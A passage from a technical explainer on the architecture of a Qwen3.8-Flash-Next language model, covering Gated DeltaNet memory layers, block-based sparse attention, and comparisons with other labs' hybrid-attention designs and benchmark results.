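The normalization is a small change to a standard operation called RMSNorm, which divides a vector x by its root mean square and multiplies each channel by a learned factor. The zero-centred version writes that factor as 1 + w:

y = (1 + w) ⊙ x / RMS(x)

During training, weight decay gradually pulls parameters towards zero. When it acts on w, the factor moves towards 1. Applied directly to an ordinary factor, it would shrink the channel's signal towards zero. Qwen made the change because some of these factors had grown abnormally large in Qwen3.

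The new model replaces full attention with QSA, but only from continued pretraining onwards. For most of its training it used full attention, as Qwen3-Next did. GR replaces the single residual stream and takes over the normalization at the start of each sublayer. The new model also adds n-gram tables, which have no equivalent in Qwen3-Next.

Qwen also made smaller changes. The gate on the GDN output is now a sigmoid instead of the original design's SiLU, and Qwen reports that this consistently improved results. The team trained most of the large matrices, including those inside the experts, with the Muon optimizer, but kept the older AdamW for the router because Muon made the router unstable early in training.

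### Did the expert layer stay the same?

The expert layer differs from Qwen3-Next's only in size. Both models have 48 layers, but Qwen made the vectors and the experts 25% wider. Each expert therefore has 1.25² = 1.5625 times as many parameters, which raises the experts' total from 77.3 billion to 120.8 billion. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports the same total, counted from the configuration.

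The number of parameters active for each token rose from about 3 billion in Qwen3-Next to about 6 billion in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Only about a third of the increase came from the experts, whose active parameters grew from 1.7 billion to 2.6 billion. Most of the rest came from larger GDN and attention layers and from the new residual gates.

Compared with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the earlier model closest in total size, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has twice as many experts per layer. It runs ten routed experts instead of eight, and each expert is 640 values wide instead of 1,024. This layout was new for a Qwen model of this size, but Qwen had already used it in its flagships.

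Qwen's team also experimented mainly with the parts around the experts. Replacing some experts with n-gram tables brought no clear improvement on benchmarks, so the team added the tables without reducing the number of experts. In a full-scale comparison, the team started with the Qwen3.5 architecture, trained with Muon. Adding GR lowered the loss by 0.026 after 276 billion tokens. A refined version of GR and the n-gram layer together lowered it by another 0.032.

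## Why do three of every four layers use a fixed-size memory?

Full attention needs more arithmetic and memory for each new token as the text gets longer, whereas a GDN layer needs the same amount for every token. Qwen keeps full attention in one layer of four because a small memory can't reproduce every detail of a long text.

### What 48 attention layers would cost

The computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples it. In this model, comparing a token with one earlier token and adding in that token's value takes about 1,024 operations per query head, and each attention layer has 24 query heads. At the end of a 262,144-token text, 48 layers of full attention would need about 309 billion operations for each new token, while the model's 6 billion active parameters need only about 12 billion. With 12 attention layers, the attention figure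 falls to about 77 billion, and sparse attention reduces it further. Updating and reading the GDN memories takes about 0.2 billion operations per token across all 36 layers, regardless of the text's length.

The KV cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. SemiAnalysis lists two key heads and two value heads, each of width 256, so each attention layer stores 1,024 numbers per token, or 2 KiB at two bytes per number.

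| Cache for one conversation | 12 attention layers | 48 attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | 24 KiB | 96 KiB |
| At 262,144 tokens | 6 GiB | 24 GiB |
| At 1,000,000 tokens | 22.9 GiB | 91.6 GiB |

The index for sparse attention adds about 0.7 GiB at a million tokens. A server needs this memory for each open conversation, so the amount per conversation largely determines how many long conversations fit on one machine.

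A GDN layer has 48 heads, each with a memory of 128 × 128 values. The memories of all 36 GDN layers take up 54 MiB at two bytes per value. An attention layer's cache outgrows a GDN layer's memory after 768 tokens. Apart from this memory, a GDN layer keeps only a short window of recent inputs, as *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) confirms for the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models.

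### How the memory corrects itself

GDN is a form of linear attention, a family of methods whose total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The memory is a matrix S that links keys to values. In the simplest version, the layer stores a value v under a key k by adding the matrix k vᵀ to S, and reads with a query q by computing Sᵀq. If the query matches one stored key and is perpendicular to all the others, the result is exactly the value stored under that key.

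This version only adds to its memory, so values with similar keys accumulate, and reading one also returns parts of the others. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes this interference as the main failure that newer designs are meant to fix.

GDN fixes it with the delta rule, which first checks what the memory already returns for a key and then writes only the difference. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives four steps for each token t:

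1. Fade the old memory: S̃ = α_t S_{t−1}
2. Find the error for the new key: e_t = v_t − S̃ᵀ k_t
3. Write a fraction of the correction: S_t = S̃ + β_t k_t e_tᵀ
4. Read the output: y_t = S_tᵀ q_t

The decay gate α_t and the write gate β_t are numbers between 0 and 1. Substituting the first two steps into the third gives a single equation, where I is the identity matrix:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

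For example, suppose a 2 × 2 memory uses the keys A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), with both gates set to 1 so that nothing fades and each correction is complete. Reading with A returns the first row of the memory, and reading with B returns the second.

| Step | Memory with the delta rule | Memory with addition only |
|---|---|---|
| Write (2, 1) under A | (2, 1), (0, 0) | (2, 1), (0, 0) |
| Write (0, 5) under B | (2, 1), (0, 5) | (2, 1), (0, 5) |
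| Write (5, 0) under A | (5, 0), (0, 5) | (7, 1), (0, 5) |

Before the last write, the memory returns (2, 1) for A. Adding the error, (5, 0) − (2, 1) = (3, −1), to the first row gives the new value, (5, 0). The additive memory instead returns (7, 1), the sum of the old and new values. Both methods leave B's value unchanged.

With a write gate of 0.5 in the last step, A's value would move only halfway, to (3.5, 0.5). With a decay gate of 0.9 and a write gate of 1, B's value would fade to (0, 4.5), but A's would still end at (5, 0), because the layer computes the error after applying the decay.

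### Gates and the short convolution

The layer computes both gates from the current token's vector x_t, separately for each head. The write gate is a sigmoid, β_t = σ(W_β x_t). The decay gate is

α_t = exp[ −exp(A) · softplus(W_α x_t + b_α) ]

where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z) is always positive, which keeps α_t below 1. The learned number A (unrelated to key A above) sets a head's basic rate of forgetting, and the rest adjusts that rate to the token. If α stayed at 0.99, a stored value would lose half its strength in about 69 tokens. At 0.9999 it would take about 6,900.

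Many heads do forget quickly. *FlashQLA*, Alibaba Cloud's post about the software that runs these layers, reports noticeable decay in 60–80% of GDN heads on real data. Qwen's engineers could start those heads with an empty memory a few chunks of text before a given point and still get practically the same state at that point. Most heads therefore act somewhat like a sliding window over recent text, although the others can hold information for much longer.

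Before the layer uses its memory, a short convolution mixes each channel of the queries, keys and values with the same channel of the last few tokens. A key can then represent a short phrase instead of a single token. The layer also scales queries and keys to length 1. Without this scaling, a long key vector could make the correction overshoot.

After the read, the layer normalizes the result and multiplies each channel by an output gate:

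o_t = W_o [ σ(W_z x_t) ⊙ RMSNorm(y_t) ]

The sigmoid can only pass a channel on or reduce it, whereas the SiLU gate it replaced has no upper limit. Qwen gives no figures for the gains from this change. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small models with and without an output gate. Removing the gate consistently hurt models that used only GDN, but made little difference in hybrids with one attention layer in four. Attention may partly make up for the missing gate, so the choice of gate could matter less in a hybrid such as Qwen's.

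### Computing the memory faster

Each memory state depends on the previous one, but GPUs are fastest when they do many things at once. During training and prefill, the software therefore divides the text into chunks. It processes the tokens within each chunk in parallel and carries the memory from one chunk to the next.

Qwen's engineers found two problems with the existing Triton version of a library called FLA. It splits the calculation into many small GPU programs, or kernels, which repeatedly move the same data in and out of memory. It also has too little parallel work when there are few heads and few texts, so parts of the GPU sit idle.

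FlashQLA, their replacement, combines most of the steps into two larger kernels. When there isn't enough parallel work, it also splits a long text into sections and processes them at the same time on one GPU. For heads whose memory fades quickly, it computes each section's starting memory from the few chunks before it, which avoids an exact correction that takes more computation.

On Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, FlashQLA is two to three times as fast as the FLA version in the forward pass, which computes outputs, and about twice as fast in the backward pass, which is used only in training. These speedups apply only to the GDN calculation, so the whole model speeds up by less. FlashQLA follows a rule, given in Alibaba Cloud's post, that when one GPU handles 48 heads, a single text is split only if it has at least 8,192 tokens.

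### What a fixed-size memory loses

The delta rule works perfectly in the example because A and B are perpendicular, but in two dimensions a third key cannot be perpendicular to both. Suppose the next token writes (8, 4) under the key (0.6, 0.8). The memory returns (3, 4) for that key, so the error is (5, 0). The correction makes the new key return (8, 4), but it also changes A's value from (5, 0) to (8, 0) and B's from (0, 5) to (4, 5).

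The real memories have 128 dimensions, so each has room for at most 128 mutually perpendicular keys, but a long text has hundreds of thousands of tokens. Developers can train the model to keep what is likely to be useful, but it can't predict which name or number a later question will be about. An attention layer still has the key and value of every token, so it can find the exact token it needs when the question arrives.

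Merrill and colleagues measured how large this difference can be using RULER, a benchmark that tests how well models retrieve information from long texts. Falcon Mamba, a 7B model with only fixed-size memories, scored 68.2 at 4K tokens, 4.7 at 32K and 0.0 at 64K. Their own 7B hybrid, which has attention in a quarter of its layers and was trained on the same number of tokens, scored 85.0 at 64K. Falcon Mamba uses an older kind of memory without the delta rule, so a model with only GDN layers might do better.

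For ordinary short texts, attention seems less important. Merrill and colleagues also trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with different proportions of attention and measured their loss in bits per byte of text. At the largest size, the results were:

| Token-mixing layers | Share of attention | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 100% | 0.682 |
| 1 GDN to 1 attention | 50% | 0.674 |
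| 3 GDN to 1 attention | 25% | 0.669 |
| 7 GDN to 1 attention | 12.5% | 0.675 |
| GDN only | 0% | 0.677 |

The differences between the hybrids were small, and the models did not have exactly equal parameter counts. Spacing the attention layers evenly worked slightly better than putting most of them in the middle. This supports Qwen's layout, but Qwen's technical report includes no test of different ratios. It says only that one attention layer in four balances quality and efficiency well, and that these layers matter most for long texts.

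### Qwen's comparison of three designs

The technical report compares three kinds of token mixing in models that follow the Qwen3.5 design. Each model has 28 layers and 25 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. The team trained each one on 400 billion tokens in sequences of 4K tokens, then on 80 billion in sequences of 32K.

One model used full attention in every layer. The other two kept it in one of every four layers and used either GDN or sliding-window attention in the rest. The sliding-window layers read only the 128 most recent tokens.

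| Benchmark | Subject | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid | GDN hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 62.65 | 66.30 | 66.26 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder knowledge questions | 37.59 | 40.67 | 42.82 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 21.76 | 22.45 | 23.45 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 49.40 | 45.48 | 53.98 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 75.13 | 74.22 | 77.07 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 63.78 | 65.88 | 68.72 |
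| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 47.74 | 51.33 | 54.83 |
| EvalPlus | Python programming | 51.01 | 52.12 | 49.71 |
| MultiPL-E | Other programming languages | 39.73 | 41.93 | 47.48 |
| Average | | 49.87 | 51.15 | 53.81 |

The GDN hybrid beat full attention on every benchmark except EvalPlus, and its average was 3.94 points higher. Qwen reports one run of each design, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes five training runs of a mixture-of-experts model with 2.3 billion active parameters. The average score over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.26 points across those runs. Some of the benchmarks were different, so this is only a rough guide to the noise in Qwen's comparison. Individual scores vary more than averages, and the 1.3-point deficit on EvalPlus could easily be noise.

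It is harder to say why the GDN hybrid did better. Qwen's team warns that the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of each gain. Switching to GDN adds the memory, the gates and the convolution at once. The sliding-window hybrid, which has no compressed memory, also beat full attention by an average of 1.28 points, so some of the GDN hybrid's advantage may come from having fewer full-attention layers.

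A more serious limitation is that none of the nine benchmarks tests long texts, where a fixed-size memory should be weakest. The finished model does well on simple retrieval, scoring above 99.8 on RULER at up to 256K tokens before the team switched its 12 attention layers to sparse attention. But Qwen has published no results for a model of the same size with attention in all 48 layers, so it is unknown how much worse the hybrid does on harder long-text tasks.

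### Why the attention layers keep position encoding

Attention by itself has no information about how far apart two tokens are. The usual solution is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates parts of each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The product of a query and a key then also depends on the distance between their tokens. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next applies RoPE to 64 of the 256 values in each attention head.

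A hybrid might not need RoPE, because the GDN layers process tokens in order and their decay already favors recent text. Qwen's team kept RoPE because the version without it did about as well in pretraining but was much more prone to endless generation after post-training. The team doesn't report how often either version did this or explain the difference.

Other researchers have had good results without position encoding. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained hybrids of several sizes, mostly up to 1 billion parameters, and found that removing it from the full-attention layers improved performance on long texts. Merrill and colleagues removed RoPE from their 7B hybrid late in training, and the model scored 85.0 on RULER at 64K, compared with 76.9 with RoPE and the YaRN extension.

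Both results come from pretraining, so they wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only in post-training. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a better counterexample because it has been post-trained as an assistant. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and a similar hybrid design, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as the first frontier-level model to use no position encoding anywhere. So a model without RoPE doesn't necessarily generate endlessly, and the problem may depend on how Qwen post-trains its models.

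### What other developers found

The largest open test of a GDN hybrid supports Qwen's choice. Merrill and colleagues trained their 7B hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a similar model that uses sliding-window attention in three quarters of its layers. The hybrid reached the same MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens. When both models used YaRN, the hybrid scored 76.9 against Olmo 3's 70.9 on RULER at 64K, but it was three points behind at 4K. In the final post-trained versions, the hybrid was 4.5 points ahead on MMLU but scored 10.2 against 20.4 on a set of 2025 competition mathematics problems.

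Moonshot AI's paper *KIMI LINEAR* reports that a hybrid with the same 3:1 ratio did better than full attention on both short and long texts in training runs of 1.4 trillion tokens. Moonshot's memory layer is closely related to GDN but uses a separate decay rate for each channel instead of one per head.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, came to the opposite conclusion and went back to full attention for its model M2. Its earlier model MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention without the delta rule. According to MiniMax (2025), the hybrid scored as well as full attention on MMLU, BBH, MATH and a long-text benchmark, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. Qwen's comparison also includes the first three of those benchmarks, so good scores on them don't rule out the same problem.

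MiniMax's published figures for M2, however, compare full attention with a sliding-window hybrid (*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, 2026). The two scored the same on two RULER tasks at 32K tokens, but at 128K the hybrid fell from 90 to 72 on one and from 99 to 93 on the other. These results show that short tests can miss large losses on long texts, but they are weak evidence about GDN, which is a different alternative to full attention.

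*GLM-5* (2026) reports more direct evidence against GDN. It replaced half the layers of a finished 9B full-attention model with GDN and trained the model on another 190 billion tokens. The model's RULER score at 128K fell from 75.3 to 64.0, and its score on a test of searching through code fell from 65.8 to 56.2. But this model was converted to GDN, whereas Qwen trained with GDN from the start. MiniMax found that attention heads for retrieval form early in pretraining and that later training can hardly change them, which could explain why conversions do badly. Merrill and colleagues also trained their hybrid from the start, and it did better on long texts.

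Studies also differ on how well full attention in every layer performs. *HySparse2* (2026) reports that it was the best design in its tests, but it had the lowest average of the three designs in Qwen's comparison. Differences in data, model size and training could all contribute, so Qwen's four-point advantage may not hold for other recipes.

There is also little evidence that GDN is the best partner for attention. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) tested several kinds of linear attention at two model sizes. GDN was the most accurate at both sizes when used alone, but in hybrids, HGRN2 beat it at 340 million parameters and matched it at 1.3 billion.

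MiniMax also raised practical objections. Linear attention is more sensitive to low numerical precision, and its memory is harder to reuse. Software can cut a KV cache at any token and continue from there, for example when two conversations begin with the same instructions. A GDN memory can't be rewound, so the software has to save a copy at the right point, and each copy takes 54 MiB in this model.

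MiniMax has since moved from full attention to sparse attention rather than linear attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports the same benchmark quality as full attention and 7.6 times the decoding speed at 1 million tokens. Moonshot now combines linear and sparse attention, as Qwen does. According to Raschka, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, keeps K3's 69 linear-attention layers and uses sparse attention in the other 24.

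## How does Qwen Sparse Attention choose which earlier tokens to read?

The indexer in each attention layer scores the earlier text in blocks of four tokens and selects the 512 blocks with the highest scores. QSA follows DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which scores every earlier token separately. Scoring by block reduces the computation needed for the search to about a quarter.

### The cost of scoring every token

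DSA comes from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its indexer compares the current token t with each earlier token s:

I_ts = Σ_j w_tj ReLU(q_tj · k_s)

Each indexer head j computes its own query q_tj and weight w_tj from token t. All heads share one key k_s for token s. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer then applies ordinary attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

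That last step takes the same amount of computation at any length above 2,048 tokens, but the indexer has to score every earlier token, so its total work grows with the square of the text's length, as in full attention. Each score takes little computation, because the indexer has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers, but in a long text scoring still becomes the largest part of the work.

*ADIndex* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a DSA indexer took 54.2% of all GPU time in prefill at 128K tokens. In *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026), removing three quarters of the indexers from a 30B model cut the prefill time of a 200K-token prompt from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds. If the whole saving came from those indexers, the full set had taken about 11.7 seconds, or 60% of the original prefill time. The same calculation gives 28% at 10K tokens.

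### Scoring blocks of four tokens

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives the steps of QSA. For a token i with vector x_i, the layer does the following:

1. Compute four queries, q_i^h = RMSNorm(W_Q^h x_i), and a single key, k_i = W_K x_i, each with 128 values.
2. When four tokens complete a block b, average their keys and normalize the result: k̄_b = RMSNorm[(k_4b + k_4b+1 + k_4b+2 + k_4b+3) / 4].
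3. Add position information by rotating 64 of the 128 values, as RoPE does in the main attention. The query uses its own position, i, and the block uses the position of its first token, 4b.
4. Score every complete block: I_ib = Σ_h ReLU(q_i^h · k̄_b).
5. Take the 512 blocks with the highest scores and expand them into their 2,048 tokens.
6. Add the tokens of the unfinished last block, of which there are at most three.

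All 24 query heads of the main attention then read the same selection of up to 2,051 tokens. LMSYS point out that they use the original keys and values, so the averaged keys are used only for the search. QSA therefore reduces arithmetic and memory traffic, but not the size of the KV cache. Unlike DSA, it doesn't weight the indexer heads, so each one counts equally.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. RoPE normally rotates its fastest pair of values by one radian per token. If four neighbouring tokens had identical keys, averaging them before rotating would keep that pair at full length, while rotating them before averaging would shrink it to 47%, because the four copies would point in different directions.

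The indexer scores only complete blocks because, during training, the average of an unfinished block would include tokens that come after the current one. This would give the model information about the tokens it is supposed to predict.

### A 16-token example

Suppose a text has 16 tokens, numbered 0 to 15, and the budget is one block instead of 512. The indexer has two heads, with the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1). To keep the numbers simple, the example ignores position and scales each average key to length 1.

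| Tokens | Average key | Scaled to length 1 | First head | Second head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | (−1, 0.75) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4–7 | (2.4, 0.7) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1.24 |
| 8–11 | (4, −3) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 12–15 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

When the layer processes token 14, the last block is unfinished, so the layer chooses only from the first three. It selects tokens 4–7 and reads them along with tokens 12, 13 and 14, for a total of seven of the 15 tokens so far.

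At token 15, the last block is complete, so it is ranked against the others. If the queries stay the same, it scores 1.0 against 1.24 for tokens 4–7, and the layer reads only those four tokens, not even token 15 itself. Nothing in Qwen's formulas guarantees that recent tokens are read once their block is complete. With 512 places available, recent blocks are probably selected whenever they matter, and the GDN layers also carry recent text.

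Averaging can hide a relevant token, as the example also shows. Suppose the keys of tokens 0–3 are (3, 4), (−5, 0), (−1, −1) and (−1, 0). Scaled to length 1, token 0's key is (0.6, 0.8) and would score 1.4 by itself, more than any block. An indexer that scored tokens separately would choose it first, but averaging it with its neighbours lowers the block's score to 0.6. A small block limits this problem because each token is averaged with only three others.

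### The work at a million tokens

For the last token in a text of 1,048,576 tokens, the indexer scores 262,144 blocks, and the layer reads about 0.2% of the text. At the native length of 262,144 tokens, the layer reads 0.8%.

A block's score takes about 1,024 operations, which is four heads times 128 values times two. For one new token at the end of the million-token text, each attention layer needs roughly:

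| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Full attention, for comparison | 25.8 billion |
| QSA: scoring the blocks | 0.27 billion |
| QSA: attention over the selected tokens | 0.05 billion |

Even with blocks of four, the search takes five times as much arithmetic as the attention that follows it. The two take equal amounts at about 197,000 tokens. In decode, where memory traffic matters more, the index becomes larger than the selected keys and values at about 66,000 tokens. According to LMSYS, the indexer begins to determine a layer's workload at a few thousand tokens. Neither of the first two thresholds accounts for the work of ranking the scores, which may explain part of the difference.

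Compressing keys by a fixed factor also leaves the total scoring work growing with the square of the context length. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai et al., 2026) reports timings for an attention layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, which, like Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, combines four keys into one before scoring. At 10 million tokens, the indexer took 98% of the layer's prefill time. Qwen's model supports only a tenth of that length, so its indexer takes a smaller share of the time, but the same problem would arise in a model with a much longer context.

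### Teaching the indexer what to select

The indexer can't learn what to select directly from the usual training signal, the error in predicting the next token. A small change in a block's score usually leaves the top 512 unchanged and so has no effect on the prediction. DeepSeek and Qwen both train the indexer to imitate full attention instead.

For each token i, Qwen's team adds up the attention weights of all the heads and rescales them to sum to one. This gives a weight a_ij for every earlier token j. The indexer scores blocks, so the target for a block is the largest weight among its four tokens:

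ā_ib = max(a_i,4b , … , a_i,4b+3)

Using the maximum weight in a block, rather than the average, gives a higher score to a block with a single important token. A block with weights of 0.20, 0, 0 and 0 has the same average as one with four weights of 0.05, but its maximum is four times as large. Using the maximum partly makes up for averaging the keys, because training then rewards keys that still stand out after averaging.

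After rescaling the targets to sum to one (written â), training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

L_i = Σ_b â_ib log(â_ib / p_ib), where p_i = softmax(I_i)

The first stage trains only the indexer, while the layers still use full attention. It runs for 1,000 steps of eight 256K-token sequences, or about 2 billion tokens. The second stage switches on sparse attention and trains the whole model for 8,000 steps of 96 sequences, or about 200 billion tokens. The indexer still learns to match full attention, but only over the blocks it has selected.

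DeepSeek's first stage was almost identical, with 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens. Its second stage used 943.7 billion tokens, nearly five times as many as Qwen's, but in shorter sequences of 128K tokens.

The second stage is necessary because using the indexer straight after the first stage clearly lowered RULER scores in the Qwen team's tests on models with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. A short period of joint training brought the scores back to the level of full attention. The tests also showed that the indexer needs far fewer query heads than the main attention, and the team chose four.

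In the full-size model, the training loss with QSA closely matched the loss with full attention, staying within about 0.0001 of it. But because the loss is averaged over all tokens, it can hide failures on the few that depend on one distant detail.

### Results on short and long texts

On eight short-text benchmarks, the QSA version averaged 76.8 and the full-attention version 75.9. The QSA version scored higher on seven and 0.7 points lower on the eighth, the multilingual test MMMLU.

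These benchmarks are a weak test of the selection itself. In a text of up to 2,051 tokens, QSA selects every token, so it computes exactly the same thing as full attention. Most GSM8K and EvalPlus prompts should be shorter than that, so QSA's gains of 1.2 and 1.5 points on those benchmarks must come from differences in the trained weights or from chance. The results show that training with sparse attention did not harm the model's short-text abilities.

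*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* also compares the two versions on RULER and MRCR. MRCR here tests whether the model can reproduce the answer to a particular one of eight very similar requests in a long conversation.

| Test | Text length | Full attention | QSA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | Up to 128K | 99.84 | 99.89 | +0.05 |
| RULER | 128K–256K | 99.81 | 99.62 | −0.19 |
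| RULER | 256K–512K | 97.65 | 98.95 | +1.30 |
| RULER | 512K–1M | 90.08 | 93.00 | +2.92 |
| MRCR | 128K | 97.14 | 95.98 | −1.16 |
| MRCR | 256K | 94.20 | 93.00 | −1.20 |
| MRCR | 512K | 30.66 | 40.53 | +9.87 |
| MRCR | 1M | 20.71 | 26.44 | +5.73 |

Up to 256K tokens, the length used in training, QSA is level on RULER and about one point behind on MRCR. Beyond that length it is ahead on both, but its MRCR score falls from 93.00 at 256K to 40.53 at 512K and 26.44 at 1M. At 1M tokens, the model can still find a distinctive fact, which is mostly what RULER requires, but it usually fails to tell similar passages apart.

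Qwen's team reports no comparison of benchmark scores after post-training, the stage at which two of its other ideas turned out to be harmful.

There is little outside evidence on QSA. A user on Qwen's Hugging Face discussion page called a 4-bit version of the model "terrible after 150k context" and passed on a claim that someone had stopped the model's hallucinations by letting the indexer select more tokens. Compression to 4 bits or faulty software could also cause such problems, so the post is only a reason to test that setting.

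Kubicek and colleagues ran a more careful test, but on a different model. They added QSA-style block scoring to Qwen3.8-27B, which normally uses full attention in a quarter of its layers. At 128K tokens and above, block scoring scored lower on RULER than their own method, which groups keys by content. The test probably understates what QSA can do, because they trained only the indexers and skipped the second training stage, which Qwen had found essential.

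### Why reading less could help

It seems odd that a layer should do better when it reads less. One plausible reason is that full attention spreads its weight over every token. Suppose one token is relevant and its attention score is 14 points above all the others. The softmax then gives it a weight of

e¹⁴ / (e¹⁴ + n − 1)

where n is the number of tokens. The weight is 82% at 262,144 tokens but only 53% at 1,048,576. With 2,051 tokens, it is 99.8%. QSA keeps the number of tokens about the same at every length, so the main attention never faces more competitors than it did in training. The real advantage is smaller than in this example, because the indexer keeps the strongest competitors and discards the weakest.

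This explanation fits the table, where QSA leads only beyond the training length. It applies only if the indexer finds the relevant block, and at 1M tokens the indexer has to rank four times as many blocks as it did in training.

Unequal training is a less likely explanation. According to the published loss curves, both versions went through the last stage of continued pretraining, apparently on the same 200 billion tokens. The first stage, which used 2 billion tokens, changed only the indexer. But the technical report doesn't say outright that the full-attention model in the benchmark tables is the one from those curves.

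Kubicek and colleagues better isolated the effect of token selection by leaving the weights of Qwen3.8-27B unchanged. With their selection method, the model scored 63.9 on RULER at 10 million tokens, compared with 59.9 with full attention. On PaperTrail, their test of connecting facts across scientific papers, it scored 29.1, compared with 19.8. Sparse attention had no such advantage at lengths up to 1 million tokens. Selection alone can therefore help at extreme lengths, but the length at which it starts to help may depend on the model.

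*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a similar result from outside testers. The sparse model scored four points higher than its predecessor on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long texts. That comparison is harder to interpret because the sparse model had also trained on 944 billion more tokens.

### Sharing an index between layers

Running the search in fewer layers also reduces computation. Bai and colleagues found that neighbouring layers in a DSA model share 70–100% of their selected tokens. Their method, IndexCache, keeps the indexer in only some layers. Each of the other layers reuses the selection from the nearest earlier layer that has an indexer.

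If the model gets no further training, its performance depends heavily on which indexers remain. In a 30B model, keeping every fourth indexer lowered the average score on five long-text benchmarks from 50.2 to 43.0, while searching for the best quarter to keep gave an average of 49.9. Training each remaining indexer to imitate the average attention of all the layers it served made the search unnecessary. With this training, a model with evenly spaced indexers averaged 50.6, compared with 51.0 for a model with all its indexers.

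Sharing indexers also works in a much larger model, unless too few are kept. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) applied it to DeepSeek-V3.2 without retraining. With an eighth of the indexers, the RULER score fell by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. With one indexer in 32, it fell by 8.6 points, and the score on another long-text test, LongBench v2, fell by 29.8 points.

Those models use attention in every layer, whereas Qwen's attention layers have three GDN layers between them. Qwen's team trained a 35-billion-parameter hybrid of this kind to share indexes across attention layers. Sharing one index within each pair of attention layers halved the estimated indexer time, but RULER scores stayed below those of full attention. QSA with blocks of four matched full attention at a quarter of the indexer time.

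The team attributes the result to attention layers so far apart selecting less similar tokens. That is reasonable, but the technical report gives no figures for the overlap, and the times are estimates. The result supports choosing blocks over shared indexes for this model, though it doesn't rule out combining the two in some layers. Qwen does reuse one selection for several draft steps in the MTP module.

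Neighbouring tokens can share a search too. Qi and colleagues studied groups of 16 consecutive tokens, in which each token selects 2,048 earlier ones. If these selections didn't overlap, a group would need 32,768 distinct tokens. The most that any group needed was between 4,486 and 22,688, depending on the layer. Their method searches the full text once per group and then refines the selection for each token, which made serving 1.54 times as fast at 128K tokens. It might suit a hybrid model better than IndexCache because it doesn't depend on similarity between layers, but they tested it only on DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.1.

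### How much faster is the attention module?

Qwen measured QSA at 1 million tokens as 7.6 times as fast as full attention in prefill and 4.9 times as fast in decode. The gains began at 64K tokens and grew with length. NVIDIA repeats both figures but credits them to Alibaba, so this is not a second measurement.

The speedups are much smaller than the roughly 80-fold reduction in arithmetic. Full attention reads memory in order and keeps the GPU's matrix units busy. QSA has to rank hundreds of thousands of scores and then collect small pieces of data from all over the cache, which GPUs do less efficiently.

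Both figures cover only the indexer and the attention that follows it. If full attention took 80% of the prefill time, for example, making it 7.6 times as fast would make the whole model only 3.3 times as fast.

Kubicek and colleagues measured how QSA-style scoring affected the speed of the full Qwen3.8-27B model, serving one request at a time. At 1 million tokens on Nvidia's H200 GPUs, the first token arrived 2.3 times as fast as with full attention, but each later token took about 10% longer. On the newer B300 GPUs, the first token and later tokens both took longer than with full attention. In that setup, every GPU repeated the entire index search during prefill instead of sharing the work. Qwen3.8-27B has a different size and layout, so these numbers don't apply to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but they show how much the benefit depends on the hardware and the software that runs the indexer.

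## What does the four-branch Gated Residual change?

The Gated Residual (GR) replaces the single residual stream of earlier Qwen models with four parallel branches, which all 96 sublayers of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next read from and write to. In Qwen's tests, GR clearly beat a single stream but performed about as well as mHC, a four-branch design that DeepSeek had published eight months earlier.

### Why one stream gets crowded

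Most current language models use pre-norm, in which each sublayer normalizes the residual stream before reading it. This keeps training stable, but normalization divides the stream by its overall size, which grows as sublayers add their outputs. If all outputs have the same size and point in unrelated directions, the sum of n outputs is √n times as long as any one of them. The first output is therefore 18% as long as the sum after 30 sublayers and 10% after 96. A later sublayer can still pick out an early feature, but the feature is weak and shares its channels with everything added since.

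*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in pre-norm models, where the features in deep layers become very similar, so each extra layer contributes less. Normalizing after the addition reduces this, but the training signal then fades on its way back to the early layers.

Widening the vector everywhere would create more room, but the weight matrices would have to grow too. Baykal, Cutler and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Alternating Updates for Efficient Transformers* that doubling the width makes a model two to four times slower. They and others therefore widened only the stream and kept each sublayer's input at its normal width.

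### Earlier ways to widen the stream

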